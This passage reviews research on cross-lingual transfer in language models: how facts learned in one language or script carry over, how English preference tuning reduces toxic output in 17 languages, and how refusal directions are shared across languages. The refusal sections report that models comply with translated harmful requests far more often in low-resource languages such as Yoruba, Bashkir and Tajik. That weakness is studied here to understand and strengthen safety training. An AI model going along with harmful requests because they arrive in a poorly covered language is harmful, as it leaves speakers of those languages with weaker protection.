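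Goldman and colleagues' transfer score also adjusts for how much a model knows, and it supports a middle position. Across seven Qwen 2.5 models, the score rose quickly with size up to 14 billion parameters. A model five times that size scored only about seven points higher, though overall success kept rising because larger models knew more facts in the source language.

Li and colleagues' main proposal was to align the vocabularies before the rest of training. They first trained the model to give each English word and its translations similar vectors in every layer. During the main training, they replaced 5% of the input words with translations to maintain this alignment. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on facts from 47% to 73%.

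In their tests with English and a clone, ordinary training gave 26.5% on facts, and aligning the vocabularies first gave 90.3%. Adding the alignment objective during the main training gave no improvement, and adding it afterwards gave 28.4%. This agrees with Gaber and colleagues' results for clones with identical starting embeddings, and with the failure of their alignment penalty in English and Arabic. A link between vocabularies seems to help most when it exists before the model learns the facts.

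### A barrier between scripts

More recent and much larger models still have trouble carrying facts over between languages. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tested five models with 30 to 235 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before answering. They used Goldman and colleagues' questions and MultiLoKo, a similar test in 31 languages.

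A regression separated the effects of script, language family, the difficulty of each language's questions, and how well each model reads the language of the question. The chance of a correct answer was 12 to 13 percentage points higher when the question was in the same script as the source language. After controlling for script, it made no significant difference whether the two languages belonged to the same family, or even whether they were the same language. The models nearly always reasoned in English, but this evidently did not remove the script barrier.

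To test whether names were the problem, the researchers began the model's reasoning with the question's key name in its original language and script. The control used the same opening without the name. In Qwen3-235B, adding the name raised accuracy from 26.1% to 28.6% when the scripts differed and left it at 32.7% when they matched. In the other two models tested this way, the gap between different-script and same-script questions narrowed by only about one point.

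Names are therefore part of the barrier, but most of the gap remained. Some of it may come from the questions themselves, because a rare name often has no standard spelling in another script. The researchers also trained two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about what a name might originally have been. The models improved modestly, mostly on questions that crossed scripts, so they had stored some facts that they were failing to retrieve.

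### Shared concepts, separate facts

A model can represent "celery" in the same way in English and Arabic and still know a fact about celery only in English. A simplified picture of how a layer stores a fact shows why. Suppose that e is the vector for "Arqous" when the model reads the name in English, with length 1, and that v is a vector that promotes the concept "celery". Learning the fact adds the matrix v·eᵀ to the layer's weights. When the layer later receives a vector x, the new part of the weights adds

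(v·eᵀ)·x = (e·x)·v

For the English name, e·x is 1, so the layer adds all of v. For the Arabic name, with vector a, the layer adds (e·a)·v. If a and e are perpendicular, it adds nothing, even though the answer v is language-neutral in this picture and would be just as useful in Arabic.

Common words such as "celery" appear in many contexts in both languages, so there are many opportunities during training to align them. A new name lacks this exposure, and in Gaber and colleagues' experiments, the English and Arabic versions of each invented name also shared no tokens. The benefit of giving models an article title or an original name is consistent with this explanation.

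This explanation cannot be complete, however, because facts about people with common names transferred no better, and supplying the original name closed only part of the gap between scripts. A model may also align the two names only after the layers that look up the fact. Real models also spread a fact over many weights.

None of these studies located the weights that store a fact. Activation patching could test the explanation by copying the model's activations at an English name into an Arabic question about the same entity. A correct answer would show that the model can use the fact in Arabic once it has the right representation of the name.

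### Training against toxic text in English

Trained behaviour can carry over much better. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) trained six models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. The training raised the probability of the non-toxic continuation relative to the toxic one, and used no examples in other languages.

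The researchers then gave the models prompts that tend to lead to toxic text, in 17 languages, and generated 25 short continuations of each. They measured the share of prompts for which an automatic classifier rated at least one of the 25 continuations as toxic.

| Model | Before training | After training in English |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
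| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models probably improved less because the researchers trained fewer than 2% of the parameters in the four largest. Training also made the text less fluent by an automatic measure and some models' outputs less varied, but BLOOM's scores on knowledge and reasoning tests in four languages barely changed.

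To find out why the training carried over, Li, Yong and Bach looked for the responsible neurons in mGPT. They trained a classifier on English comments to find a direction for toxicity, then selected the 100 neurons whose output directions were closest to it. Of these, 36 were active when the model continued the English test prompts. Some of the 36 promoted related words in several languages at once, and as a group they were also active on toxic prompts in many other languages. After the English training, the group's activity fell in every language.

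Directly lowering the activity of these 36 neurons, out of 196,608 in the model, cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. This is good evidence that languages share a mechanism for producing toxic text. It makes the transfer between languages unsurprising, though it doesn't prove that preference training works only through these neurons.

The effect was smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the languages with the least training text in mGPT. The more closely a model's representations of sentences in a language matched those of their English translations, the more the training reduced toxicity in that language (correlation 0.73). Toxicity fell most in related languages written in Latin script, so the correlation doesn't show whether the reduction depends on the match between representations, similarity to English or the amount of training text.

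### One direction for refusal

Li, Yong and Bach recount that earlier studies had found English preference training carries over less well when it aims to make models refuse malicious requests. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined how models represent refusal internally. They translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages and measured how often models complied with the harmful ones. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba, a West African language with little training text.

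For each language, the average difference between the model's states for harmful and harmless requests gave a direction associated with refusal. These directions were roughly parallel across languages.

The researchers then added a direction from English, German or Thai to the model's states as it processed harmful requests in all 14 languages. Compliance fell to near zero in most of the 14, whichever language the direction came from. In Gemma 2 9B, the English direction reduced compliance to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

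This shows that a signal from one language can trigger refusal in many others. It is weaker evidence about whether the model recognises harmful requests in those languages, because the experimenters supplied the signal. It also doesn't show that English safety training produced the refusals in German, since the developers of these models may have used safety data in several languages. Li, Yong and Bach's experiment is better evidence about training because its safety training used only English data.

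Wang and colleagues suggest that the weak point is recognising harmful requests. They scored how clearly the model's internal states separated harmful from harmless requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English and between 0.20 and 0.33 for German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese. But Yoruba scored higher than German, even though the model refused far more reliably in German, so this measure alone does not explain the failures to refuse.

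In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Bashkir is a Turkic language of Russia, and Tajik is closely related to Persian but uses Cyrillic script.

| Language | Complied with harmful requests | After adding the English direction | Separation of harmful and harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
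| English | 5% | | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Yoruba | 62% | | 0.09 |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 0.07 |

Ivanova concludes that refusal directions are shared across languages to varying degrees. The Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to the English one, but those for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba differed substantially from it. The Bashkir and Tajik directions did not reliably control refusal in any language, including their own. One likely reason is that the model so rarely refuses in these languages that the difference between harmful and harmless requests contains little information about refusal.

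Even so, the English direction cut compliance in Bashkir and Tajik by about half. The model can refuse in these languages but usually doesn't do so unaided. Users therefore have weaker protection in the languages with the least training text. Belarusian may have done better because it is related to Russian and shares much of its vocabulary and grammar, but three languages in one model are too few to tell.

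### Why behaviour might transfer where facts do not

No study has compared facts and trained behaviour in the same models under equal conditions, so any explanation is partly conjecture. The closest comparison is in *PreAlign*. The model with ordinary training, after being fine-tuned in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 79.8% on this task in English and 74.9% in the clone. On facts it had learned in English, it scored 26.5% in the clone, where guessing gives 25%. A network can therefore transfer a skill between languages while transferring almost no facts. The two tests differ in other ways, though, because the model learned the skill in a separate stage after its main training.

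The most plausible explanation is that training a behaviour can reuse connections that already exist. In mGPT, the neurons behind toxic text already responded to several languages, so English training only had to make them less active. In the simplified picture above, toxic prompts in English and Spanish would have similar vectors, so changing the model's response to one would affect its response to the other. To learn a new fact, however, the model must form a link to a new name, and it can't learn from English text alone how that name is spelled in Arabic.

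Repetition may also matter. All 24,576 preference pairs push the model towards the same change in behaviour, and a change that works for many different English prompts has a good chance of working for Spanish ones. Learning about Arqous, by contrast, teaches the model little about any other invented thing. Timing may matter too, since developers usually train behaviour after the languages have had time to align, whereas Gaber and colleagues mixed in their facts throughout training.

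The contrast may come partly from how researchers measure transfer. Halving the rate of toxic text or harmful answers counts as substantial transfer, even if training in the target language would have removed nearly all of them. Gaber and colleagues use a much stricter standard, comparing each foreign exposure with a native one. Researchers could apply the same standard to behaviour by measuring how many English preference pairs have the same effect as one Hindi pair.

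Refusal also shows that a trained behaviour does not always carry over. Transfer may depend on whether the model uses features shared between the languages to recognise the situation that should trigger the behaviour. That would explain why toxicity training worked least well in poorly aligned languages and why models so often fail to refuse in Bashkir.

Researchers could use Gaber and colleagues' two copies of English to test directly whether trained behaviour carries over by reusing shared features. They could train a model against toxic text in one copy and measure toxicity in the other, first with separate embeddings and then with half-tied ones. If shared features are responsible, the behaviour should transfer only when the embeddings are half tied, as facts do. If it also transferred with separate embeddings, shared vocabulary could not fully explain it, and repetition or timing would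 become more likely explanations. To test timing, researchers could teach a finished multilingual model new facts in English and ask about them in its other languages.
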